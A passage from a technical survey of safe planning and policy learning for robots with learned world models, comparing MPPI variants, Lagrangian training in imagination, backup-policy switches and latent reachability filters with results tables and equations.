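In a second simulation, a drone had to fly through a narrow corridor near the ground. Neural Shield had no crashes even with plans of ten steps. The drone began to descend before any obstacle came within the planning horizon, because the barrier already represented what lay beyond that horizon. Shield MPPI consistently avoided crashes only with longer plans. With the longest plans, Neural Shield stayed safe but got through the corridor less often. Yin and colleagues attribute this drop in success to the growing variance of the planner's estimate.

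They then drove the real car on a dirt track lined with drainage pipes. In one trial the task cost rewarded the car for entering unsafe states. MPPI steered straight for the nearest edge and crashed, and Shield MPPI crashed at the first turn. Neural Shield completed ten laps without a collision, though the reward made the car swerve from side to side towards the edges. In another trial the target speed was dangerously high. MPPI crashed at the second turn and Shield MPPI at the seventh, while Neural Shield had no accidents.

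Rewarding crashes is a demanding test because a planner that only trades penalties against rewards may choose to crash. Resampling probably helped here by removing most unsafe plans before the planner took their costs into account. But ten laps of a single track provide little evidence about rare failures, and the planner still averages its samples, which could produce an unsafe plan.

### Risk-Triggered Search: a search only after an alarm

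In Risk-Triggered Search, Deng and colleagues keep every learned part, including the risk head, fixed while the robot works. In most of their tasks, the system checks 25 steps of the policy's plan, divided into five blocks. The risk head scores the predicted latent state and action of each block, and any score above a threshold raises an alarm.

After an alarm, the cross-entropy method runs for three rounds, each with 128 candidates and eight elites, making 385 evaluations including the final mean. The search minimises a combination of a candidate's distance from the policy's plan and a smooth measure of risk. The system then discards every candidate with a block above the threshold and chooses the remaining one closest to the policy's plan, using the modified distance that favours moving along a wall over stopping at it. This avoids the averaging problem because the robot executes a single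 candidate, and the mean has to pass the same test as the others.

When no candidate passes, the system either outputs a zero action or takes the candidate with the lowest smooth risk. Neither is sure to be safe, because an arm in motion may keep moving when its motors do nothing, and the least risky candidate has still failed the risk test.

The risk head needs the world model's predictions to rank plans well. Deng and colleagues scored its rankings of plans that all start from the same image, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version given only the image scored 0.5, since the image is the same for every plan. Adding the raw actions raised the score to 0.55 in a two-room navigation task and 0.53 on Reacher, a simulated jointed arm. With the predicted latent states, it reached 0.79 on both.

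The main results compare the frozen policy alone with the full system. A safe arrival is a run that reaches the goal without a violation on the way.

| Task | Safe arrivals, policy | Safe arrivals, full system | Violations, policy | Violations, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 75.50% | 88.17% | 21.50% | 2.33% |
| Reacher | 8.50% | 50.17% | 84.50% | 37.83% |
| Unseen mazes | 50.00% | 77.34% | 50.00% | 8.59% |
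| Moving a cube | 97.49% | 97.89% | 2.31% | 1.14% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 75.62% | 75.66% | 16.51% | 15.43% |

Reacher had the largest gain, but more than a third of its runs still entered the forbidden zone, possibly because the system allowed only four searches per run on this task, after which the robot followed the unprotected policy. This limit explains at most part of the problem, since violations were still 31.83 per cent with a search at every alarm and 25 steps between plans instead of 15. That rate is much higher than the risk head's detection results would suggest. In separate tests on Reacher, it flagged all 18 dangerous plans proposed by the policy and 313 of 330 dangerous candidates.

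Staying close to the policy's plan also led to more violations than choosing the plan with the lowest total risk. A comparison controller did the latter, using the same world model and risk heads. On Reacher, it had about as many safe arrivals (50.50 per cent) and far fewer violations (22.00 per cent). On the two navigation tasks, it had slightly fewer violations but reached the goal much less often. The two controllers replanned at different intervals, so the comparison is not exact, but the result makes sense because the permitted plan closest to a dangerous one will often score just below the threshold, where a small error in the risk head matters most.

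The system added little on the two tasks that involve pushing or gripping. On the T-shaped block, a search that only minimised distance to the goal, with no safety model, did slightly better on both measures. On the cube, fine-tuning the policy against the risk head gave 99.00 per cent safe arrivals and 0.60 per cent violations, but the same fine-tuning made the policy worse at pushing the T.

False refusals were part of the problem. In one cube run, the policy's plan would have reached the goal safely within four steps, but it was refused because its later blocks, which the robot would never have executed, drifted out of bounds. The search then selected a plan to stand still, and the robot never reached the goal. With the T-shaped block, no single threshold worked well. A lenient threshold refused none of 242 safe plans but caught only 3.5 per cent of dangerous candidates. A stricter one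 caught 96.5 per cent but refused 17 safe plans, and in 139 searches no candidate passed. Safe arrivals fell by 1.3 percentage points overall.

Deng and colleagues also prove that if the policy's plan passes the alarm's risk test, a full search would return the same plan, because its distance from itself is zero and every other candidate's is larger. The system can therefore skip the search without changing its actions. In 1,968 paired runs, it took exactly the same actions as a version that searched at every decision, and used between 18 and 70 per cent less computing time.

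The proposition guarantees that behaviour is unchanged when the risk head raises no alarm, but not that the behaviour is safe. In the maze tests, the risk head missed 4 of the 78 dangerous plans that the policy proposed. The proposition applies to those four as well, so the robot would execute them as proposed even if it searched every time.

The share of safe arrivals can also rise while safety gets worse. In the mazes, limiting searches to half of the decisions raised safe arrivals from 75.78 to 83.85 per cent, because fewer cautious detours ran out of time, but it also raised violations from 9.11 to 15.89 per cent.

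### Safer versions of MPPI

In October 2026, two groups proposed fixes for MPPI's weaknesses. Both use safety functions that engineers specify or compute instead of learned ones, so their results concern the planner, not the accuracy of a safety model.

Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral*, point out that MPPI's average is the exact solution to the problem

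$$\min_u\;\sum_j w_j\,\lVert u-u_j\rVert^2 ,$$

which contains no constraints. They add the obstacles, the limits on the controls and a terminal safe set, and solve the result with sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a method that repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem around the current plan. Apart from a constant, the sum is the squared distance from the average, so the solver looks for the permitted plan nearest to it. In the pillar example, that plan just touches the pillar on one side or the other.

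The full method, ReSQ-MPPI, also corrects the samples with a reachability value computed beforehand for a simplified car. It then starts the solver from MPPI's plan and uses the solver's answer as the next nominal plan. In 100 simulated drives through a cluttered area, a controller that used only SQP collided in 71 per cent of runs. MPPI with samples corrected by the reachability value had no collisions and reached the goal in 91 per cent of runs. ReSQ-MPPI also had no collisions, and it reached the goal in 96 per cent of runs at about two-thirds of the cost.

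Adding constraints to the average was not enough by itself. When the solver tracked MPPI's plan but did not start from it, and MPPI did not use the solver's solution, 55 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The constraints are soft, so the solver can violate them for a penalty, and the car reuses its previous plan when the solver finds no feasible one in time. ReSQ-MPPI therefore makes the car more likely to find a safe plan but does not guarantee that it will.

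Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, apply a barrier filter to every action in every simulation, and again to the averaged action before the robot executes it. The executed action is therefore safe if the filter works. In the pillar example, however, the filter might receive an averaged action aimed straight at the pillar and stop the robot, as at the wall.

Filtering each simulation also limits what the planner can ever find. An earlier method merges the barriers of several obstacles into one smooth function,

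$$h_\rho=-\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\big(e^{-\rho h_1}+e^{-\rho h_2}\big),$$

where a larger ρ gives a closer approximation to the smaller of h₁ and h₂. Midway between two obstacles the barriers are equal, and the merged value is lower than either by (ln 2)/ρ. In one test the true value in the middle of the gap was 0.606. With ρ = 1 the loss is 0.693, so the merged value is negative and the filter closes a gap that is really safe. With ρ = 2 the loss is only 0.347 and the gap is open.

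More samples cannot reopen the gap, because the filter corrects every simulation before it reaches the gap. In 1,050 runs with a loss larger than the available margin, the robot never got through. At one setting where the gap was barely open, it failed in all 50 runs because none of the planner's samples went through the opening. Using the smallest barrier itself and enforcing every barrier whose value is close to it fixes the closed gap. In a test with nine constraints, enforcing all of these barriers led to no violations, while enforcing only the smallest led to some.

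Coker and Cui prove that the robot stays in the safe set if it moves in continuous time and the filter always finds a suitable correction of limited size. A real controller acts in discrete steps, and large steps can carry the robot out of the set, but the robot never left it with steps of 2 milliseconds.

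## Experiments that train a policy inside a world model

A planner that simulates hundreds of plans before every action may be too slow for a fast-moving robot. A learning algorithm can instead do the simulating beforehand, by running a policy inside a world model many times and improving it. The finished policy then turns each state into an action without a search. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) calls this training in imagination when the policy updates involve no contact with the real environment.

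### From imagined trajectories to a policy

A round of training usually has four steps:

1. Take starting states from recorded experience.
2. Run the current policy from those states inside the world model, often for about 15 steps.
3. Add up the predicted reward and cost of each imagined trajectory. Critics often estimate what would come after the last step.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that trajectories with high reward and low cost become more likely.

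Random errors in the predicted scores largely average out over many trajectories, but Timor and colleagues prove that a systematic bias in a learned reward does not. The same reasoning applies to a learned cost. For example, if a safety model always misses contact with glass, more imagined trajectories will not correct that error.

The finished policy doesn't use the safety model unless an engineer adds a filter. A planner can reject a dangerous plan just before acting on it, but without a filter the safety model influences the policy's behaviour only through training, and any errors it makes during training carry over into the policy.

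### Putting a price on cost

Most of these systems turn the CMDP into a Lagrangian problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\theta)-\lambda\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big).$$

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, J_R and J_C are its expected reward and cost, d is the cost limit, and the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price by

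$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\bar c-d)\big),$$

where c̄ is the average cost of recent trajectories and α is a step size. C-MCTS tunes its multiplier in much the same way, but runs a tree search where these systems update a policy.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses this rule to train vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It scores 16 imagined trajectories at a time, with a cost limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. For example, if the multiplier is 0.2 and the average predicted cost is 0.36, the new multiplier is 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.208.

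The system then measures each trajectory's reward and cost in standard deviations from the average of its group. A trajectory with a reward one standard deviation above average and a cost two standard deviations above average scores 1 − 0.208 × 2 = 0.584. Because the score is positive, training makes this trajectory more likely, even though it is among the most dangerous in its group. If the average cost stayed at 0.36, the score would turn negative only after 38 updates.

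*SafeDojo* trains for only 20 to 100 updates, so its results depend heavily on the starting penalty weight. On one task, the robot finished without a collision in 38 per cent of runs with a starting weight of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6.

### Locally optimal in the policy's weights

Training changes the policy's weights in small steps and can stop wherever no small change improves the Lagrangian score. A policy that steers the delivery robot along route C can get stuck there, just like a planner that adjusts a single trajectory, because a small change to the weights shifts the path only slightly. The training methods also deliberately keep each step small. *SafeDojo*, for example, removes any incentive to raise an action's probability by more than 28 per cent or lower it by more than 20 per cent in one update.

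*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) reports a clear case of a learner that missed a better policy. The system, CA-MAMBA, controlled eight soldiers fighting eight opponents in the video game StarCraft. Each lost soldier added 1 to the cost, and survivors generally counted as lost too if any enemies remained at the end. When cost had a fixed weight of 1, equal to that of reward, the team won 97 per cent of battles at an average cost of 1.75. When cost had a weight of 5, the team avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8. The first policy is better on both measures, so it is better at any weight, but the learner with the higher weight never reached it. This may be because the learner takes small steps, or because its imagined trajectories last only 14 steps and often end before the final charge.

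As in any CMDP, the limit applies only to the average cost. A limit of 2 per episode allows nineteen episodes without a collision and one with a cost of 40. Under *SafeDojo*'s limit of 0.2, every imagined trajectory could also hit the obstacle briefly, because the model predicts a contact probability for each control step and a trajectory's cost is the average of the 16 highest. Three steps of certain contact and none elsewhere give a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19.

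### Searching during operation or training beforehand

*SafeDreamer* tested both planning and policy training with the same kind of world model. Its planner samples 500 plans of 15 steps with the cross-entropy method and refines them over six rounds. If enough plans satisfy the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost. The other version trains a policy on imagined trajectories of the same length.

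The planner extrapolates the cost of a short plan to a whole episode. If the cost limit is 2 for a 1,000-step episode, a 15-step plan must have a predicted cost of at most 0.03. The experiments with camera images used a limit of 2 because a learned cost model rarely predicts exactly zero, even in a safe state, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan.

Neither version was better on every task. The planner earned more reward on a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict where they were going. On a box-pushing task, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly. The planner struggled to find this trick, probably because it considered too few plans and too short a horizon. Each method therefore has its own local optima, since a planner can miss a skill that takes long practice to discover, and a trained policy can't work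 out a new response to its current situation.

On five tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer's trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3 per cent lower costs. In a racing simulation where skidding counted as a cost, its return was 763 and its cost 0.04, compared with 775 and 580 for DreamerV3, a learner that ignores cost. On a harder track with barriers, training for safety reduced the return from 32.2 to 25.3 and the cost from 56.4 to 0.43. SafeDreamer keeps updating its world model, cost model and critics from new experience, so these results are for a safety model that keeps learning.

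*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) combines the two approaches in a system called SPOWL. At each step, a policy proposes one action and a planner with a three-step horizon proposes another. The robot takes the planner's action only if the critics predict at least as much reward as for the policy's action, and no more cost. More than 60 per cent of actions came from the planner.

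The planner's cost limit also changes during training. A plan's predicted reward and predicted cost must both be at least as good as the average for the policy's plans. In tests, strict fixed limits stopped the robot from exploring, and loose ones led to many more violations. A limit on only the three planned steps was especially hard to set, since allowing a cost of 1 per plan permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

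The table lists returns and costs per episode after 5 million steps. TD-MPC2 is a planner that ignores cost. Doggo and Ant are legged robots.

| Task | SPOWL return | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer cost | TD-MPC2 return | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
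| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

SPOWL was much safer than TD-MPC2 and earned more reward than SafeDreamer on every task. Several of SafeDreamer's zero-violation results come from robots that achieved almost nothing. SafeDreamer couldn't begin collecting data on the Ant task because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the task may end sooner. The robots in this comparison received position and range readings, whereas SafeDreamer's own experiments mostly used camera images.

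SPOWL's two tests compare a plan with the policy's own proposal, which helps early in training, when the critics rate nearly everything as dangerous. But if the policy is dangerous, a plan can pass by being only slightly less dangerous. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training. SPOWL keeps updating all its learned parts. If the cost critic were frozen instead, its errors would affect both proposals, so comparing them would not reveal a hazard the critic had never learned.

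### Correcting a pretrained policy with new data

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) pretrains on recorded data and then continues learning in the task environment. In simulation, the recorded data for each task came from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy, with 200 trajectories from each. A reachability function estimates the chance that the robot will stay safe. Training puts more weight on reward where this chance is high and on reducing cost where it is low.

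When the second phase begins, FOSP freezes the pretrained policy and starts training a new one. Both policies propose an action, and FOSP picks one at random, with a higher probability for the action with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. The old policy keeps early behaviour from deteriorating while the new one learns. FOSP also continues to train the safety model, including the world model, the cost critics and the reachability function.

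The figures below show results before and after this second phase, with a version of SafeDreamer that went through the same two phases.

| Task | FOSP return | FOSP cost | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 12.7 → 19.2 | 1.5 → 0.02 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 8.9 → 10.7 | 10.2 → 4.5 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 1.3 → 10.3 | 17.8 → 0.12 |
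| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 3.6 → 12.7 | 8.6 → 0.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 6.9 → 9.8 | 0.7 → 0.09 |

Further learning reduced FOSP's costs by 78 to 99 per cent and raised every return. Recorded data alone were not enough on the harder tasks. However, the policy and the safety model both changed, so the table doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

The mix of recordings also affected the policy, which was reckless when most recordings were safe and overcautious when most were unsafe. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the world model predicting costs poorly when it has seen too few examples of either kind.

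They also tested a robot arm on three reaching tasks with unfamiliar obstacles or targets, after pretraining it on 200 recorded movements. The arm hit an obstacle in 50 to 60 per cent of tests before further learning and in 20 to 30 per cent afterwards, with 20 tests per task at each stage. During learning, the rate was 40 to 45 per cent. Correcting the models therefore involved physical collisions. A frozen system would avoid this learning phase but keep its original collision rate.

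### Training against a frozen safety model

Unlike the other systems, *SafeDojo* trains in two phases. For each group of four tasks, it first fits a video world model and a small safety network to 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions. The safety network takes the world model's current latent state and the next eight control steps, and predicts the chance of contact at each step. In the second phase, training updates only the policy and the multiplier, while both networks and a classifier that recognises success stay fixed.

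The tests had two levels. Level I placed obstacles near the object the robot had to move, and Level II placed them further along its path. All methods trained only on Level I. Safe success means finishing the task without touching an obstacle. The collision rates below are averages over the 16 individual tasks.

| Method | Safe success, Level I | Collisions, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Collisions, Level II |
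|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 39.0% | 36.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS, a barrier filter | 28.5% | 18.5% | 30.5% | 11.5% |
| WMPO, a world model without costs | 44.9% | 35.6% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| SafeVLA, a cost limit without a world model | 45.0% | 28.8% | 49.5% | 24.1% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.6% | 26.3% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA on Level I came mostly from completing more tasks, since the two had nearly the same collision rate. On Level II the lead disappeared, and SafeDojo collided slightly more often than SafeVLA. AEGIS collided least but finished the fewest tasks.

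Removing the frozen safety network lowered safe success on one task from 48 to 38 per cent. SafeDojo also needed fewer unsafe trajectories than SafeVLA, with 750 in its fixed data compared with the 4,282 that SafeVLA went through while training on one group of tasks.

On a physical robot, SafeDojo safely completed 35 of 50 trials, ten on each of five tasks, compared with 18 for SafeVLA, the next best. The training used no unsafe data from the real robot. The difference is encouraging, but SafeDojo still failed or touched the obstacle in 15 trials.

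### How imagined cost differs from real cost

A policy can meet its limit inside the world model and exceed it outside. Shmueli and Shperberg split the difference between real and imagined cost over H steps into two kinds of error:

$$J_C-\hat J_C=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

B_c is the average error in the predicted cost of the current step. B_V is the average error in the predicted future cost that results from predicting the wrong next state. Both averages cover the states that the real system visits, so a model that is accurate on its training data can still give a large difference when the policy visits states outside that data.

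In the experiments, the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was 33 per cent in the StarCraft battle and 35 per cent for a simulated two-legged robot. In StarCraft, errors in the cost predictor amounted to less than 1 per cent of the real cost, so the underestimate probably came mainly from errors in the predicted states. If so, improving or retraining the safety model alone would have done little to reduce it.

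With a discount of 0.99 and 14 steps, a margin large enough to cover the worst case was no help, because its formula gives a number larger than any possible difference once the transition error exceeds 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. CA-MAMBA instead sets its multiplier from the measured cost of real episodes. In the battle, it averaged 2.05 losses this way, compared with 2.49 when the multiplier used imagined cost, and the team won 95 per cent of battles either way. With three runs of each, the difference in losses is about as large as the variation between runs. Even with measured costs, if the cost predictor misses an unsafe action entirely, the multiplier can rise indefinitely without steering the policy away from that action.

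CA-MAMBA's world model keeps learning from real episodes, so continued learning alone does not remove the underestimate. SafeDojo is more exposed to this error because its models are frozen and its multiplier uses imagined cost. At the chosen checkpoint, its average predicted cost was 0.101, below the limit of 0.2, but the paper notes that this does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment.

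### Frozen and updated models compared

| System | Frozen while the policy learns its task | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | Nothing | World model, cost model, critics, policy |
| SPOWL | Nothing | World model, cost model, critics, policy |
| FOSP, second phase | The pretrained policy | World model, cost critics, reachability function, new policy |
| CA-MAMBA | Nothing | World model, cost predictor, critics, policy, multiplier |
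| SafeDojo | World model, safety network, success classifier | Policy, multiplier |

Only SafeDojo provides evidence about a frozen safety model, and its experiments don't include a version that keeps updating the model. Comparing its results with those of the other systems would not show how freezing the model affects performance or safety, because the robots, tasks and definitions of cost all differ.

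Research on world models without safety costs is divided on whether to freeze the model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes DiWA, which adapts robot policies entirely inside a frozen world model. *WoVR* (2026) instead occasionally refines its world model with trajectories from the improved policy, because the policy's actions drift away from the original model's training data.

A direct comparison would start from one set of pretrained networks and train the same policy in four ways: with the safety model and world model both frozen, with only the safety model updated, with only the world model updated, and with both updated. Each version would need the same number of policy updates and the same real data for setting the multiplier. Otherwise, an updated model might do better only because its policy received more information. The tests would also need to include a change in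 the environment, such as a slippery floor, because a frozen model is most likely to fail there.

The main result should be the share of episodes with a violation, reported alongside the return. Violations that occur while collecting data for updates should also count. Researchers need about 1,500 episodes per version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 3 per cent from one of 5 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level.

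## Trials on physical robots

Physical robots have little time for search, and a mistake may break something. Most hardware trials therefore use a simpler method than planning with constraints. A task policy proposes one action, a pretrained safety model scores it, and a backup policy takes over when the predicted danger exceeds a threshold.

### The switch to a backup policy

If D is the danger score and ε the threshold, the robot executes

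$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } D(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\ a_t^{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

Suppose the delivery robot proposes route A and the switch rejects it. The backup policy then brakes or backs away, and the switch doesn't look for another route. A planner that used the same safety model in its search could compare the alternatives and continue the delivery by a good detour, route B. However, the switch evaluates one proposal per decision, while a planner evaluates hundreds, so the switch has fewer chances to encounter an action that the safety model wrongly rates as safe. The backup policy also needs no knowledge of the task, so one safety model can supervise a neural network or a person with a joystick.

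The robot-learning systems of 2026 follow *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which combined a critic like SQRL's with a recovery policy that searches for the action the critic scores lowest. The task, on a surgical research robot, was to bring the tip of an instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only an overhead camera. Each algorithm had three training runs. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method.

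Recovery RL updates its safety critic after every step and also keeps training its recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried switching these updates off in a simulated task where an arm pulls one block out from among others without toppling any. This reduced performance much less than leaving out the pretraining did. The experiment is one of the few direct comparisons between a frozen and an updated safety model, though it covers a single task.

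In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not get the robot out of it. A more accurate critic would not have prevented these failures unless it had also detected the danger earlier.

The switch complicates learning because the robot sometimes executes an action that the task policy did not choose. Recovery RL records the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one, so the task policy learns as if the switch were part of its environment. Without this relabelling, the policy kept proposing the same unsafe actions and rarely completed the task. However, a policy trained with relabelling may depend on the switch and could act unsafely if an engineer later removes it.

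### Learning a task under a fixed safety model

In Failure-Aware RL, Li and colleagues first train a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model from demonstrations of the task, of escapes from near-failures, and of failures. The task policy then keeps learning on the robot while the other two stay fixed. To demonstrate failures on hardware, a person steered the arm into the kinds it was likely to encounter later. Collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

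The safety test looks only a short way ahead. The world model simulates what would happen if the task policy stayed in control for H more steps, predicts a failure signal C at each step, and adds up the discounted predictions:

$$C_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,C(z_i,a_i).$$

Here z is the latent state. If C_H exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. For example, with a discount of 0.9 and predictions of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the next three steps, the sum is 0.09 + 0.243 = 0.333, which would exceed a threshold of 0.3 and trigger the switch.

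This test predicts whether the task policy is about to fail, but it doesn't check whether the recovery policy can still prevent the failure. The method of Yun and colleagues simulates the backup policy to check this. With a short horizon, the test may predict a failure only when it is too late for any recovery.

The hardware trials used a Franka arm on three tasks:

- pushing an object, treated as fragile, to a target behind a wall without hitting the wall
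- pushing an object to a target while a person moves a decorative flower into the way
- kicking a ball towards a target across uneven artificial turf without letting it roll out of bounds

Each method trained for 50 episodes per task. Failure-Aware RL reduced failures that needed human intervention by an average of 73.1 per cent compared with Uni-O4, the same learning algorithm without the switch. This comparison counts failed state-action pairs, so an accident that lasts several steps may count several times, and the number of human interventions may have fallen by a different amount.

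Li and colleagues also report an average performance gain of 11.3 per cent. The table shows the average returns from which this number comes.

| Task | Uni-O4, before → after | Gain | Failure-Aware RL, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object | 343 → 369 | 7.5% | 350 → 364 | 3.9% |
| Moving flower | 263 → 308 | 17.4% | 321 → 385 | 19.6% |
| Football | 513 → 616 | 20.1% | 579 → 639 | 10.4% |

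The 11.3 per cent improvement is measured from Failure-Aware RL's own starting point. By the same measure, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0 per cent. Failure-Aware RL finished with higher returns on two of the three tasks, but it also started higher on all three, although Li and colleagues state that both methods began from the same pretrained policy. This initial difference may be chance, since the initial returns varied widely, or the switch may already have been helping. The trials therefore provide evidence of a large reduction in failures with little or no loss of performance, but they don't establish that the switch makes the robot learn faster.

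### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the switch should also improve learning. It uses the advantage of an action, which measures how much better the action is than the task policy's average choice in the same state. There are three assumptions:

1. The task policy sometimes proposes risky actions.
2. In every state, the recovery policy chooses a safe action with a probability of at least 1 − ε_rec.
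3. Safe actions have an average advantage at least δ higher than risky ones.

If p is the average probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, the theorem states that the switch adds at least

$$p\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

to the policy's improvement. With p = 0.1, δ = 2 and ε_rec = 0.05, the first term is 0.19. The second term stands for the loss when the recovery policy makes a mistake.

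The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. It is plausible on the football task, where a ball that rolls out of bounds can't reach the target, but false for the delivery robot if the reward ignores accidents, because the dangerous route A then has the highest return. Safety constraints matter most in cases like this, where the most rewarding behavior is dangerous.

The original wording also did not rule out a case where safe actions are better on average but the recovery policy picks useless ones, such as standing still. A later workshop version by Li and colleagues fixes this by comparing the recovery policy's own safe actions with the task policy's risky ones. The result then follows almost immediately from the assumption. Neither version considers errors in the world model, and the theorem concerns the return, so it gives no limit on how often the robot fails.

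Another complication is that Failure-Aware RL uses PPO to train the task policy on the recovery actions that the robot executed, whereas Recovery RL relabels them. PPO normally assumes that the actions came from the policy it is improving, but the recovery actions did not.

### A planner in place of the backup policy

Li and colleagues tested the parts of their system on four simulated tasks, with a million steps of learning each. Overall, the full system had 43.6 per cent fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4. In one variation, they replaced the world-model test with a critic from Recovery RL, which estimates future danger without simulating any steps. In another, they replaced the recovery policy with MPPI, a planner that sampled action sequences in the world model, discarded those above the safety threshold and chose the remaining one with the highest predicted return. The table shows the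 number of failed episodes, averaged over the training runs.

| Task | Full system | Recovery RL critic | MPPI as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Football within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The full system had the fewest failures on every task. The difference was largest in football, where the critic led to 92 per cent more failures and MPPI to 130 per cent more. On the vase task, results varied so much between runs that the differences could be due to chance.

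The comparison with MPPI comes close to testing this article's central design, because the planner searched for the best plan that a frozen safety model allowed. The planner did worse than a recovery policy trained on 120 demonstrations of escapes, but it had only a world model trained on demonstrations of the task and of failures. It also chose the permitted plan with the highest return, although the robot was already in danger and a wide safety margin mattered more.

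On Recovery RL's two block-extraction tasks, by contrast, a planner that minimised the critic's score over several predicted steps was a much better backup than a learned policy that minimised the same score. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensated for errors in the critic. The two results are compatible if performance depends on the source of the escape behaviour. In the earlier result, the policy imitated real escapes and beat a planner that optimised for reward. In Recovery RL, the planner optimised for safety, and the policy it beat had only the critic to learn from.

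### Failures that only a camera can show

An engineer can write a formula for the distance between an arm and a wall, but not for whether sweets are spilling out of a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn constraints of the second kind from labelled images. A person marks the images that show a failure, and a classifier ℓ learns to assign negative values to the latent states of those images and positive values to all others.

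The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To find the states that lead to them, a latent safety filter solves a reachability equation inside a frozen world model:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The value of a latent state z is the lower of its own margin and the value of the best next state z′ that the robot can reach. Suppose a state has a margin of 0.6, and its two possible actions lead to states with values of −0.5 and 0.3. Its value is 0.3, because the robot can choose the second action. If only the first action existed, the value would be −0.5, although the robot has not yet failed.

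Reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution from imagined runs, so the robot does not have to spill anything during this stage. It also yields a backup policy that always steers toward the highest value. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip.

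Training needs a discounted version of the equation,

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

and the discount again hides distant failures. Suppose every state before a certain failure has a margin of 0.6, the failure itself has a margin of −0.5, and γ is 0.9. The value k steps before the failure is then 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.9ᵏ, which is already positive at six steps. A filter that intervenes only at negative values would react five steps before the failure. With a threshold of 0.3, which Nakamura and colleagues used on their robot, it would react at twelve.

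The filter can also account only for outcomes that the world model can predict. In a car simulation, Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data, and the filter then classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car. This error is overly cautious, but the same limitation can cause dangerous errors.

The hardware task was to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data was 1,300 recorded movements, of which 1,000 were random, 150 were safe lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled. The filter screened commands from a person controlling the arm remotely and from two learned policies. One policy learned from good demonstrations, while the other learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the sweets inside.

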